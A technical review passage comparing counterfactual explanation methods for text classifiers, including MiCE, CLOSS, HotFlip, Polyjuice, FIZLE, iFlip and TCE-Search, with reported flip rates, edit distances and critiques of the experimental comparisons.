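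For text classifiers, the best evidence of usefulness is still what researchers found with their own tools, such as a classifier that relied on "4/10" more than on the rest of the review. Ross and colleagues did not test whether other people could find such faults with MiCE. TCE-Search could be tested like the methods above, with the video game shop's analyst as a participant. Her group would predict the classifier's labels for altered reviews, look at rewrites of the original reviews, and predict again. A second group would see only the default counterfactuals. If both groups improved equally, the search would have helped no more than showing the nearest review in the shop's own files.

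## Editors guided by the classifier's gradients

A black-box search has to run the classifier on each changed text to measure the effect of the change. If the classifier is a neural network with open weights, its gradients give an estimate of the effect of every possible change at once.

HotFlip, a method from 2018, is the simplest example. For each word in the text, the gradient ∇ lists how fast the target class's score would rise if each number in the word's embedding went up a little. If a swap changes the embedding from e_old to e_new, the score should change by roughly

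(e_new − e_old) · ∇

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. The gradient takes one run of the network forwards and one backwards. After that, simple arithmetic is enough to score all 600,000 one-word swaps in a 20-word sentence with a vocabulary of 30,000 words. HotFlip then combines the best swaps in a beam search.

The estimate is rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing "dull" with "entertaining" is a large one. It also doesn't reflect whether the new word fits the sentence.

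HotFlip's performance depends heavily on its search. Pope and Fern rebuilt it for classifiers that read word pieces. With the beam width of 10 that its developers suggested for editing single characters, it failed on 37.0 percent of short film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier. When Pope and Fern widened the beam to 100 and required candidates from the same text to change different positions, the failure rate fell to 7.1 percent, although the gradients were no better.

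### MiCE: blank out the important words and refill them

MiCE, the editor by Ross and colleagues, uses gradients to choose where to edit and a language model to write the new text. Ross and colleagues first train the editor, a version of T5, a language model that can fill gaps of several words. For each training text, they take the gradient of the label's score at every token and sum the absolute values of its entries to measure that token's importance. They blank out the most important tokens, between 20 and 55 percent of the text, and put the label in front. The editor learns to restore the missing words from the label and the remaining text. Because the gaps tend to fall on words such as "dull" and "wooden", it learns which words go with which label.

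In the second stage, the editor receives the label the user wants instead of the real one. To make a positive review negative, MiCE blanks out its most important tokens, writes "negative" in front and samples 15 ways of filling the gaps. A binary search between 0 and 55 percent, starting at about 28 percent, sets the share of the text to blank out. If one of the 15 versions flips the label, MiCE tries about 14 percent next, and if none does, it tries about 41 percent. After four steps, it has narrowed the range to about 3 percentage points. If no version has flipped the label by then, MiCE keeps the three with the highest probability of the target label and edits them again, for up to three rounds in total.

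Ross and colleagues tested the gradients by comparing this editor with one trained on randomly blanked words. The distances are word edits per word of the original.

| Task | Flip rate, gradient | Flip rate, random | Distance, gradient | Distance, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 100% | 100% | 0.173 | 0.257 |
| Newsgroup topics | 99.2% | 96.8% | 0.261 | 0.378 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 91.5% | 79.9% | 0.331 | 0.440 |

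On film reviews, using the gradients didn't change the flip rate, but it made the edits a third smaller. On the multiple-choice questions, which are harder, it also raised the flip rate. Ross and colleagues describe the random masking as a change to the first stage, so the table mainly shows what gradients add to the editor's training, not how much they help MiCE choose where to edit a particular review.

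MiCE's edits are about as small as human edits. On the 76 film reviews that people had also rewritten, the human edits came to 0.149 and MiCE's to 0.179. But MiCE edited only about 30 percent of the words that people had edited. This is expected, since the people were changing the review's actual verdict, while MiCE was changing the classifier's prediction.

Ross and colleagues also used the edits to look for faults that affect many reviews. After seeing an edit change "7/10" to "4/10", they took the 902 rewrites that changed at most 5 percent of the words and compared how often MiCE removed or inserted each token with how often it occurs in reviews. The tokens it removed most disproportionately were "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" when the target was negative, and "4/10" when it was positive. The classifier therefore relied on scores in more than one review.

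In another test, they planted a flaw in a reading-comprehension dataset by putting the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer in 10 percent of the training texts. A classifier trained on these texts could learn to rely on the phrase instead of the rest of the text. In one example, MiCE switched the classifier's answer from "All" to "Three" by adding a sentence that began with the phrase and mentioned three of the children in the story. A developer who saw the phrase in several such edits would know to check whether the classifier relied on it. Counting edits doesn't require gradients, so an analyst could also apply it to rewrites from TCE-Search.

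MiCE fills all its gaps at once, so a rewrite may include changes that were not needed to flip the label. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

### CLOSS: change the embeddings, then look for words

Pope and Fern's CLOSS uses gradients to propose the new words as well. It starts with a problem much like the one Wachter and colleagues posed in 2017, but for embeddings:

minimise CE(M(E′), y′) + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

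E′ is the list of changed embeddings, and CE(M(E′), y′) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier M gives to the target label y′. The second term penalizes the sum of the changes to the individual token embeddings eⱼ, so most tokens stay close to where they were.

The optimised embeddings don't correspond to words, so CLOSS has to convert them back to text. BERT and RoBERTa classifiers are adapted from language models, which have an output layer that turns their internal numbers into word probabilities. Pope and Fern retrain such a layer on the 1,000 texts they want to explain, then attach it to the classifier. CLOSS optimises the embeddings for 30 steps, and at each step the output layer supplies one new word for every position, giving 30 candidates per position.

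The next step is to estimate the Shapley values. Suppose a review has 40 tokens and CLOSS may change at most 15 percent of them. It picks the six positions where a gradient score is highest, which leaves 180 candidates. In each trial it puts three randomly chosen candidates into the review and runs the classifier. The estimate for a candidate s is

(average gain in trials with s) − (average gain in trials without s)

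where the gain is the rise in the target probability. If trials with "awful" gain 0.30 on average and trials without it gain 0.18, "awful" has a value of 0.12. With 300 trials, each candidate takes part in five on average.

A beam search then builds the rewrite, trying the candidates with the highest values first. It ranks texts by their target probability minus the share of tokens changed, and stops when the predicted label first flips. For texts with a target probability below the 0.5 threshold, TCE-Search gives the same ranking if it uses word edits and a heuristic weight of one third.

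Pope and Fern compared CLOSS with HotFlip and four black-box adversarial methods. BERT-Attack and BAE take replacement words from a language model, while PWWS and TextFooler use synonyms. Pope and Fern ran all four without their usual rules for preserving a text's meaning. The table gives the percentage of texts on which each method failed to flip the label within the 15 percent limit. The second task is to decide whether a passage answers a question.

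| Method | Access | Reviews, RoBERTa | Reviews, BERT | Questions, RoBERTa | Questions, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | White-box | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| HotFlip, improved | White-box | 7.1 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| BERT-Attack | Black-box | 6.3 | 22.2 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| PWWS | Black-box | 12.1 | 11.7 | 16.0 | 8.7 |
| TextFooler | Black-box | 12.7 | 21.0 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| BAE | Black-box | 16.6 | 25.1 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

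A white-box method did best in every column. The margin over the best black-box method was 2 or 3 percentage points in three columns and almost 8 in the other. CLOSS also made smaller edits than BERT-Attack on the RoBERTa reviews, changing 3.1 percent of the tokens compared with 4.4 percent, but it used about twice as many classifier queries.

Removing parts of CLOSS one at a time shows where its advantage comes from. These results are for short film reviews and RoBERTa.

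| Version | Failures | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72.4 |
| Without optimised embeddings | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63.3 |
| Without the retrained output layer | 5.5% | 3.2% | 73.7 |
| Without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 84.5 |

The Shapley step matters most. Without it, CLOSS ranks the candidates by the gradient score of their position, fails more than twice as often and makes much larger edits. The trials behind the Shapley values use only the classifier's outputs, so a black-box search could also run them. Optimising the embeddings does need gradients. It prevents about three failures per hundred reviews but makes the text less natural. Without this optimisation, CLOSS failed slightly more often than BERT-Attack (7.3 against 6.3 percent), even though it still used gradients to choose positions. Much of CLOSS's lead therefore seems to come from careful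 testing of combinations, and less from white-box access.

CLOSS can only replace tokens, not insert or delete them. Pope and Fern noticed that it sometimes turned a sentiment word into a non-word, possibly because it had no other way to remove the word.

### What gradients cost

Gradients take little computation. MiCE needs at most seven backward passes per text, compared with up to 420 forward passes of the classifier. Measuring importance by deleting each token in turn would take 230 queries for a 230-token review, while a single backward pass scores every token.

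The main drawback of using gradients is that these editors work with fewer classifiers. Ross and colleagues call MiCE model-agnostic, but they mean it works with any differentiable model, which in practice is a neural network whose weights the user has. CLOSS works with even fewer because its classifier must be built on a pretrained language model.

Raw gradients can also be noisy. For images, *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026) reports that edits worked better with the gradients of a smoother copy of the classifier than with the classifier's own. One could train a neural network to copy a random forest's outputs, use the network's gradients to propose edits, and check those edits on the forest. But the copy would need retraining whenever the forest changed, and TCE-Search is meant to avoid that kind of retraining.

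### TCE-Search against MiCE

Gilo and Markovitch compared their search with MiCE in 2022 and 2024, on four sentiment datasets. To let MiCE run, they explained the RoBERTa-large classifier that Ross and colleagues had trained on film reviews. It correctly classified 91 to 95 percent of the film sentences, business reviews and game reviews, and 83 percent of the airline tweets. The table gives word edits per word, with their search limited to 2,000 language model calls.

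| Dataset | Search, 2022 | MiCE, 2022 | Search, 2024 | MiCE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.150 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.256 |
| Airline (tweets about airlines) | 0.260 | 0.302 | tied | tied |
| Amazon (video game reviews) | 0.303 | 0.566 | 0.448 | 0.320 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.256 | 0.232 | 0.560 | 0.266 |

In 2022 the search won on three datasets and came close on the fourth, but in 2024 it won only on SST. On Yelp it changed more than twice as many words as MiCE.

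The 2024 comparison also used embedding distance and tree distance, and the search performed best on all four datasets with both. TCE-Search minimises whichever distance it is given, whereas MiCE always tries to blank out as little text as possible. Gilo and Markovitch gave each rival method ten candidates to choose from, but ten is a small number if none was generated to minimise the distance being measured. The result supports their main claim, that a user can change the distance without retraining. It is weak evidence about whether gradients help, since a gradient-guided editor designed for embedding distance might do better.

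The reversal between 2022 and 2024 is harder to explain, because several things changed at once:

- **New operators.** Because insertion and deletion make each extension more expensive, 2,000 calls in 2024 pay for about as many extensions of a 20-word sentence as 1,200 did in 2022. But the 2022 version already reached 0.325 on Yelp with 1,000 calls, so the higher price alone does not explain 0.560.
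- **Text length.** The 2022 datasets left out texts of more than 200 words, and the 2024 comparison allowed up to 256. Longer texts favour MiCE, which tries the same number of rewrites whatever the length.
- **Temperature scaling.** Gilo and Markovitch used it for RoBERTa in 2022, but their 2024 description of the experiment does not mention it.
- **Failures.** In 2022 they listed MiCE among the methods that guarantee a valid result. In 2024 they wrote that it offers no such guarantee, and they used the default counterfactual when it failed.

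The random forest results help separate these causes. On SST, the search's distance hardly changed with the random forest, from 0.086 to 0.088, but rose by 38 percent with RoBERTa. New operators or a different sample of sentences should have affected both classifiers. Temperature scaling applied only to RoBERTa, so its absence is a plausible cause of the rise. On Yelp and Amazon, the search got much worse with both classifiers, which points to the operators, the length of the texts or the preparation of the data. Rerunning the 2024 search with the 2022 temperature, and then with insertion and deletion switched off, would resolve much of the uncertainty about these causes.

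MiCE's scores also changed, which no change to TCE-Search can explain. Its distance on Amazon fell by 43 percent, from 0.566 to 0.320, although using default counterfactuals for failures would normally have raised it. The 2022 figure of 0.566 looks suspicious because it exceeds the 55 percent of the text that MiCE can blank out in one round. Ross and colleagues had warned that their editor sometimes produces broken output when it has to fill many gaps, and this may have happened on Amazon in 2022.

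Class balance also affects such averages. In their 2022 random forest experiments, Gilo and Markovitch balanced the classes by removing texts from the larger one. When they kept the natural mix instead, the search's average distance fell from 0.127 to 0.087 on Yelp and from 0.189 to 0.070 on film plots.

In both comparisons, the search does well on single sentences, and MiCE does better on Yelp, which has the longest texts. This fits how the methods work. On a short sentence, TCE-Search can try every one-word change its operators allow. On a long review, it uses most of its budget on words that don't matter, while MiCE starts with the words that do. If the analyst at the video game shop replaced her random forest with a neural network of her own and wanted the fewest word edits in long reviews, she should probably try MiCE first.

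### Importance scores as hints for language models

After comparing five methods in 2024, McAleese and Keane recommended combining gradient-based editing with large language models, which write more natural text but often fail to flip the label. Researchers have since tried giving a language model a list of the words that matter most to the classifier, but the results are weaker than MiCE's.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *FitCF*, scored words by their importance to a BERT classifier and put the top ones in the prompt. They used two black-box methods, LIME and SHAP, and two white-box methods, plain gradients and integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a blank input to the text). To check the scores, they measured how far BERT's probability fell when they removed the top words. On news stories, in the runs with their largest model, the drop was 0.53 for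 both LIME and SHAP, 0.32 for integrated gradients and 0.12 for plain gradients, so the black-box methods were better at finding the words that BERT relied on.

They also tested removing the list of hint words. With the same large model and plain gradients, this lowered the flip rate on news from 77.0 to 41.5 percent. The drop is weaker support for the hints than it suggests, because the version with hints had almost completely rewritten the stories, making 0.99 word edits per word compared with 0.36 without hints. With the other three scoring methods, removing the hints lowered the flip rate by only 2 to 4.5 percentage points.

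Another problem with these flip rates is that the important words came from BERT, but the language model that wrote each rewrite also decided whether the label had flipped. The experiment therefore tested whether one model's important words help change another model's decision, whereas a black-box explanation requires the classifier's own decision to change.

*iFlip* avoids this problem by checking each rewrite with the classifier it explains. The experiments included two controls, in which the feedback on a failed rewrite named either random words or the least important ones. The table averages the flip rates for a 7-billion-parameter model over four tasks: film reviews, news stories, and two ways of editing pairs of sentences.

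| Feedback | Most important words | Least important words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 78.9% | 77.0% |
| AttnLRP (traces the decision back through the network) | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| SHAP | 77.9% | 78.3% |
| LIME | 74.8% | 75.1% |

Feedback that named randomly chosen words flipped an average of 80.0 percent of labels, more than feedback based on any of the importance scores, while giving no feedback flipped 74.8 percent. For SHAP and LIME, naming the least important words worked slightly better than naming the most important ones. These differences are small and vary from task to task, but they give little reason to compute importance scores to flip more labels. Naming the most important words did produce edits about 11 percent smaller than naming the least important ones.

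The likely reason, according to *iFlip*, is that prompted language models often rephrase whole sentences instead of changing only the words they are given. MiCE and TIGTEC can change only the words they blank out, so choosing better blanks directly produces smaller edits.

The classifier's confidence, which is the same signal that guides TCE-Search, gave the highest average flip rate for this model, 80.9 percent.

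## Generative models and prompted language models

A generative model produces a whole rewrite at once, so it can restructure a sentence or replace a phrase without passing through half-edited texts. Early methods trained a model specifically to write counterfactuals, while newer ones mostly prompt a general-purpose language model.

### Generators trained to rewrite sentences

Wu and colleagues built Polyjuice by fine-tuning GPT-2 on pairs of sentences from existing counterfactual datasets. Each training example contains an original sentence, a control code and the rewritten sentence. The code names the kind of change, such as negation, a different quantifier or a new word order. To use the trained model, a user enters a sentence and the code for the change they want. If they leave the code out, the model generates one.

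Polyjuice generates rewrites without using the classifier. To explain a decision, one generates many rewrites, runs the classifier on them and keeps those that change its prediction most. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* therefore describes Polyjuice as mainly a dataset generator, which becomes an explanation method only when this filtering step is added.

Tailor, published in 2022 by Ross, Peters, Wu and others, also edits single sentences according to control codes. Its codes come from a representation of the sentence's meaning, so they can specify roughly who did what to whom.

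Both methods depend on suitable training data. Bhan and colleagues point out that pairs of originals and counterfactuals do not exist for every classification problem. For example, an analyst who sorts customer reviews into "delivery", "price" and "quality" would probably have to write the pairs herself.

### TCE-Search against Polyjuice and Tailor

Gilo and Markovitch compared the three methods on single-sentence texts, with a random forest as the classifier. The table gives the average number of word edits per word of the original text.

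| Dataset | TCE-Search | Polyjuice | Tailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.085 | 0.562 | 0.658 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.148 | 0.692 | 0.800 |
| Airline (tweets about airlines) | 0.174 | 0.723 | 0.763 |
| Amazon (video game reviews) | 0.229 | 0.591 | 0.715 |
| Science (Reddit comments) | 0.266 | 0.678 | 0.716 |
| AGNews (business or sports news) | 0.140 | 0.799 | 0.818 |

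In a 20-word film review sentence, this means fewer than two edits for TCE-Search and about eleven for Polyjuice. TCE-Search also did better on every dataset in embedding distance and tree distance.

The budgets were very unequal. Polyjuice and Tailor each wrote ten candidates per text, from which Gilo and Markovitch picked the nearest valid one, while TCE-Search could make 2,000 language model calls. Gilo and Markovitch acknowledge the difference and count one call per generated text. This understates the generators' computation somewhat, because GPT-2 writes one word piece at a time and needs 25 steps for a 25-piece sentence. Even so, Polyjuice could have written far more than ten candidates with the computation the search used, and a larger set would probably have contained closer ones.

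The averages also include default counterfactuals for the texts where none of the ten candidates was valid, and the paper does not report how many there were. They were probably common on AGNews, because negating a sentence or changing its quantifiers seldom turns business news into sports news. Polyjuice and Tailor also have nearly the same scores there by word edits (0.799 and 0.818) and by embedding distance (0.313 and 0.311), as one would expect if both often fell back on the same training texts.

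The comparison shows that ten samples from a general rewriter are a poor substitute for a search. It does not test how well a generator would do with 2,000 calls and a filter for the distance in question.

### Does a new requirement mean retraining?

Gilo and Markovitch prefer search to generative models. They argue that a generative model learns to minimise one particular loss, so a user whose requirements change may have to retrain the model.

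Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues (2024) note in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* that Polyjuice needs a dataset of sentence pairs for each control code, so adding a new kind of change requires new training data. To use a new distance, however, the user can keep the model, generate more candidates and rank them by that distance, as Gilo and Markovitch did in their own comparison. This is wasteful because the generator keeps producing the same kinds of sentences whichever distance is used to rank them.

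GYC, the method of *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, is a clearer exception, because it uses a pretrained GPT-2 and never trains it. When GPT-2 writes a text, it stores intermediate results for every word piece so far, and these influence what comes next. GYC adds adjustable numbers to the stored results and optimises them separately for each text. It starts by adjusting them until GPT-2 reproduces the original, one word piece after another from left to right. Then it changes them further to maximise

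L = λ_p · L_p + λ_r · L_r + λ_H · L_H

L_p is the log-probability of the original text, which keeps the output close to that text. L_r is higher when GPT-2 is likely to write texts that score well on the user's condition, for example a negative label. L_H is higher when the outputs vary more. Only L_p counts at first. Once GPT-2 can reproduce the original, its weight λ_p falls and the other two weights rise.

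The condition can come from any program that takes a text and returns a score. If the program has no gradients, GYC samples K texts y¹ to yᴷ, asks the program for their scores r¹ to rᴷ, and uses

L_r = Σ rᵏ · log p(yᵏ)

If one sampled text scores 0.9 and another 0.1, maximising L_r gives the log-probability of the first nine times the weight of the second. This needs only the program's outputs, so in principle GYC could explain a random forest. For classifiers with gradients, GYC replaces L_r with a term that uses the classifier's score directly.

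GYC needs no training for a new classifier or condition. But it measures closeness by how probable the original text remains, which does not correspond to any distance a user would name. In one published example, it changes "1st time burnt pizza was horrible" to "1st time burnt coffee was delicious", although swapping pizza for coffee does nothing to change the sentiment. A user could try subtracting her own distance from each text's score, but nobody has reported testing this. GYC is also slow because it optimises for every text. It took about nine times as long as MiCE when Chemmengath and colleagues timed both.

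### Giving the requirement as an instruction

A prompted language model needs neither training nor optimisation. FIZLE, by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, has two versions. The naive version uses a single prompt that contains the text and the classifier's label, and asks for a counterfactual with the target label "by making minimal changes to the input text". The guided version first asks the model to list the words that caused the label, then asks it to rewrite the text by changing as few of those words as possible. FitCF, the 2025 method that puts importance scores into the prompt, refines this idea by taking the word list from a classifier instead.

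Users can ask a prompted language model for rewrites that keep the meaning, avoid slang or leave product names unchanged by adding a sentence to the prompt, so the retraining argument does not apply to this kind of generator.

A sentence in a prompt is a weak way to set a distance, however, because the prompt does not define "minimal", which could refer to characters, words or meaning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave the same naive prompt to several models and ran a DistilBERT classifier on the results. The edit distances below are the number of changed characters divided by the length of the longer text.

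| Model | Film reviews, flip rate | Film reviews, edit distance | News, flip rate | News, edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.2% | 0.236 | 49.0% | 0.325 |
| GPT-4 | 99.6% | 0.226 | 84.4% | 0.278 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 0.560 | 90.1% | 0.549 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0.642 | 66.6% | 0.485 |
| Llama 3 8B | 97.3% | 0.522 | 75.4% | 0.505 |

With the same instruction, GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o flipped the same number of labels on film reviews, but GPT-4o changed two and a half times as much text. Users can therefore get much larger edits when their provider replaces the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that providers often retire older models, so users need to evaluate the method again each time.

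The guided prompt reduces the edits but also lowers the flip rate. With GPT-4o, the edit distance on news fell from 0.549 to 0.192 and the flip rate from 90.1 to 62.5 percent.

The same experiment shows that a flip rate means little on its own. Polyjuice flipped 96.9 percent of the film review labels, but with an edit distance of 0.884. It works on sentences and these reviews are much longer, so its output had little in common with the original.

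### Five methods on the same classifier

McAleese and Keane compared trained, prompted and gradient-guided methods in 2024. They used 1,000 texts each from SST-2, a dataset of film review sentences, and QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. Each dataset had its own BERT classifier, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the FIZLE rewrites. They ran a simplified version of CLOSS that keeps the Shapley values but omits the embedding optimisation, and let it change at most 30 percent of the tokens. Similarity is 1 minus the normalised edit distance.

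| Method | Flip rate, SST-2 | Flip rate, QNLI | Similarity, SST-2 | Similarity, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 96% | 99% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 489 | 102 |
| FIZLE, naive | 88% | 42% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | 69 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 26% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
| HotFlip | 63% | 88% | 0.86 | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 39% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 139 | 80 |

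The 88 percent flip rate on film reviews is high for a method that never runs the classifier on its rewrites. GPT-4 Turbo and BERT mostly associate the same words with positive sentiment, so BERT usually labels a rewrite negative when it reads as negative.

This agreement does not hold on QNLI. McAleese and Keane conclude that, on some datasets, a method can't always determine how much each token matters without the classifier's gradients. But FIZLE never tested its rewrites on the classifier, and the task may also be harder for a model that edits by meaning. To make a sentence answer a question, a writer usually has to add the missing information, but a classifier may respond to something simpler, such as words that the question and the sentence share. CLOSS can find such a weakness by trial and error, while a model with only a prompt writes what would convince a reader. FIZLE's rewrites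 are therefore less informative about the classifier's faults, even when they succeed. For example, a prompted model would be unlikely to change only "7/10" to "4/10" in a glowing review, as MiCE did.

The language models' texts had much lower perplexity, partly because a model that is free to rephrase can replace an unusual sentence with a more predictable one. Polyjuice had the lowest perplexity on SST-2 and the lowest similarity. On QNLI, it often returned only a question, so McAleese and Keane had to attach the answer sentence with a separate program before the classifier could use the result.

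### iFlip: prompt, test and try again

The obvious remedy for failed rewrites is to test them and ask for another. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, built iFlip around this idea in four steps:

1. A language model writes a rewrite of the original text for the target label.
2. The classifier labels the rewrite. If it gives the target label, iFlip returns the rewrite and stops.
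3. Otherwise, the language model receives the original, the failed rewrite, both labels and some feedback, and writes a new version.
4. The loop goes back to step 2 until a rewrite succeeds or the limit on attempts is reached.

The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of important words, or the language model's written critique of its own rewrite. A combined version uses confidence, SHAP scores and the critique.

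The table shows flip rates for a BERT classifier on texts rewritten by Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with the average cosine similarity to the original in brackets. CGG is a prompting method that marks the most important quarter of the words, and Causal What-Ifs lets the model revise its own work without feedback from the classifier. On SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, the methods edited either the first sentence (the premise) or the second (the hypothesis).

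| Method | Film reviews | News (four topics) | SNLI, premise | SNLI, hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, naive | 68.4% (0.900) | 16.4% (0.864) | 45.4% (0.901) | 52.4% (0.918) |
| CGG | 86.3% (0.877) | 36.4% (0.697) | 20.0% (0.881) | 28.3% (0.938) |
| Causal What-Ifs | 84.8% (0.821) | 43.6% (0.570) | 48.2% (0.842) | 51.8% (0.920) |
| iFlip, confidence | 99.6% (0.855) | 72.6% (0.521) | 46.6% (0.895) | 56.2% (0.871) |
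| iFlip, critique | 98.0% (0.878) | 73.2% (0.536) | 59.6% (0.895) | 75.4% (0.906) |
| iFlip, combined | 97.0% (0.868) | 97.5% (0.465) | 51.2% (0.916) | 60.7% (0.932) |

On film reviews, the loop flipped nearly every label, and similarity fell only a little. On news, it flipped between 73 and 98 percent of the labels, depending on the feedback, compared with 16 percent for FIZLE.

iFlip's news rewrites were not small edits, though. Their average similarity scores ranged from 0.465 to 0.536, measured with the same encoder that TCE-Search uses. These scores are closer to the 0.37 that the encoder gave to unlike sentences in one collection than to the 0.84 it gave to similar ones. FIZLE's score of 0.864 is misleadingly high, since most of its rewrites made small changes that failed to flip the label. Some of iFlip's lower similarity therefore reflects harder texts that it flipped and FIZLE did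 not.

Wang and colleagues report that iFlip had 78.8 percent higher validity but 4.95 percent lower similarity than rival methods, as relative changes averaged over all models, datasets and rivals. For Qwen3-32B on news, iFlip's similarity was about 40 percent below FIZLE's. They also write that iFlip had the highest flip rates on all datasets and models, but this is true only of its best version. For SNLI premises with Qwen3-32B, five of iFlip's seven kinds of feedback did worse than Causal What-Ifs.

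Most of the benefit seems to come from repeated attempts and checks, since the smallest model did nearly as well without feedback.

When Wang and colleagues let the loop continue after the first success, the language model often revised a valid rewrite into one that no longer flipped the label, so the flip rate fell. The later versions read more fluently but usually changed more of the text. Storing each valid rewrite and returning the best one at the end, as TCE-Search does, would largely solve this problem. Extra attempts could then only help, although the results suggest that further polishing by the language model rarely brings a valid rewrite closer to the original.

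Wang and colleagues also had three people rate each method's rewrites of ten news stories on a six-point scale. For overall satisfaction, iFlip averaged 5.13, FIZLE 2.93 and CGG 2.67. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 30 ratings per method, but ten stories from one dataset are a narrow sample. FIZLE and CGG also flipped only 16 to 53 percent of the news labels, depending on the model that wrote the rewrites. A rewrite that leaves the label unchanged is unlikely to satisfy a rater, so the ratings may mostly reflect the difference in flip rates. Wang and colleagues did not ask the participants to predict the classifier's behaviour.

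### When a model explains its own decisions

If the classifier is itself a language model, one can ask it directly what would have changed its answer. Mayne and colleagues found that models change the input more than necessary by default, and fail to flip the answer when told to make the smallest change. They also checked whether this depended on the distance measure. They asked Llama 3.3 70B whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million, then asked it to edit the description so that its answer would flip. The table gives the share of edits that flipped the answer and how far those edits overshot the smallest edit that would have flipped it, as a share of the greatest distance in the data.

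| Distance | Valid, no limit on size | Overshoot | Valid, smallest change | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gower (average difference per feature) | 100% | 0.139 | 15.2% | 0.031 |
| L1, scaled | 100% | 0.140 | 12.7% | 0.017 |
| L2, scaled | 100% | 0.103 | 11.9% | 0.000 |
| Sentence embeddings | 100% | 0.585 | 11.9% | 0.128 |

The pattern was the same for all four distances. The prompt that asked for the smallest change defined how the researchers would measure it, so vague wording doesn't explain the failures. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for the stronger models. When Mayne and colleagues asked which of four houses was nearest to a given one, o3 was right every time, and two other reasoning models were right in at least 98 percent of cases.

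The models were poor at predicting their own labels. When asked to make a cheap house expensive, o3 chose the largest house allowed (five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet) in 46 percent of cases. This is a safe way to flip the label, but it shows almost nothing about where the boundary lies. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found that it never tried to predict its own answer and wrote about the classifier as if it were some other model. Instructing it to predict its own answer for each candidate raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

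These inputs were short descriptions built from two to four features. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) also used ordinary text and tested seven open models. On film review sentences, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 produced valid counterfactuals 99 percent of the time, but the average edit distance was 72 percent of the longer text's length. When the model had to name the decisive words and change only those, the distance fell to 30 percent and validity to 86 percent.

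Arithmetic problems were much harder. In one example, a box of sweets ends up weighing 16 pounds, and Llama 3.1 70B had to change the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the first weight from 2 to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the new problem, the model answered 26.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also found that a model's counterfactuals have to be tested in a new conversation. On the arithmetic problems, none of the counterfactuals from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model were valid when the same model was tested on them this way. When the conversation still contained the original problem and the request for a particular answer, 86 percent appeared valid, presumably because the request indicated which answer the model was supposed to give.

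Kalyvas and colleagues reported a more favourable result in September 2026. When asked for a counterfactual in the same conversation as its original decision, Llama 3.1 70B flipped its own label for 96 percent of film reviews, with an average edit distance of 14 percent. Asking it to identify the important words first reduced the distance to 8 percent and the flip rate to 89 percent. These edits are much smaller than those on the single sentences above, but the two sets of reviews differ. In a 500-word review, 14 percent is about 70 words, while a search might need to change only a few.

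### What an explicit distance adds

A made-up example shows the remaining difference between a loop such as iFlip and a search that minimises a distance. An analyst's classifier labels this 13-word game review negative: "the controls are precise but the story is dull and far too long". She wants a positive version.

| Rewrite of the review | Word edits | Positive probability |
|---|---|---|
| "…but the story is gripping and far too long" | 1 | 0.42 |
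| "…and the story is gripping from start to finish" | 6 | 0.93 |
| "…but the story is gripping and never too long" | 2 | 0.58 |

Suppose the language model writes the top version first. The label stays negative, so the loop prompts for another version and gets the one with six edits. The classifier labels that one positive, so the loop stops. It never tries the version with two edits, and wouldn't prefer it if it did, because the program doesn't compare distances. TCE-Search could reach the two-edit version from the top one by replacing one word, and a later run with a lower heuristic weight would favour it.

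The loop could work more like a search without any training. The program could ask for several rewrites at a time, discard the invalid ones and keep the nearest by the user's distance. It could also undo the changes in a successful rewrite one by one and query the classifier each time. In the example, restoring "but" would probably keep the label positive. But restoring single words within "from start to finish" would produce nonsense such as "gripping from far to finish", so the program would have to undo whole phrases.

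The third addition is a queue of unfinished rewrites, scored by distance and confidence as in TCE-Search. The language model would be one more edit operator, and the loop could return to the one-edit version after the six-edit version succeeds. CELL and ReCo-MCTS already combine language models with searches that compare candidates, but only ReCo-MCTS includes distance in its score, and it works on tables.

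Such a hybrid could still return only what the language model proposes. If the model tends to rephrase whole sentences, the queue will hold few small edits, and single-word operators would have to supply them. A call to a model with 32 billion parameters also takes far more computation than a call to DistilBERT or GPT-2, so the computation TCE-Search uses for 2,000 calls would cover many fewer calls to the larger model. On short texts, where a few single-word changes are often enough, the smaller models are probably the better choice. The larger model is more likely to be worth using for changes like the one from "far too long" to "from start to finish", where several words have to change together for the text to read well.
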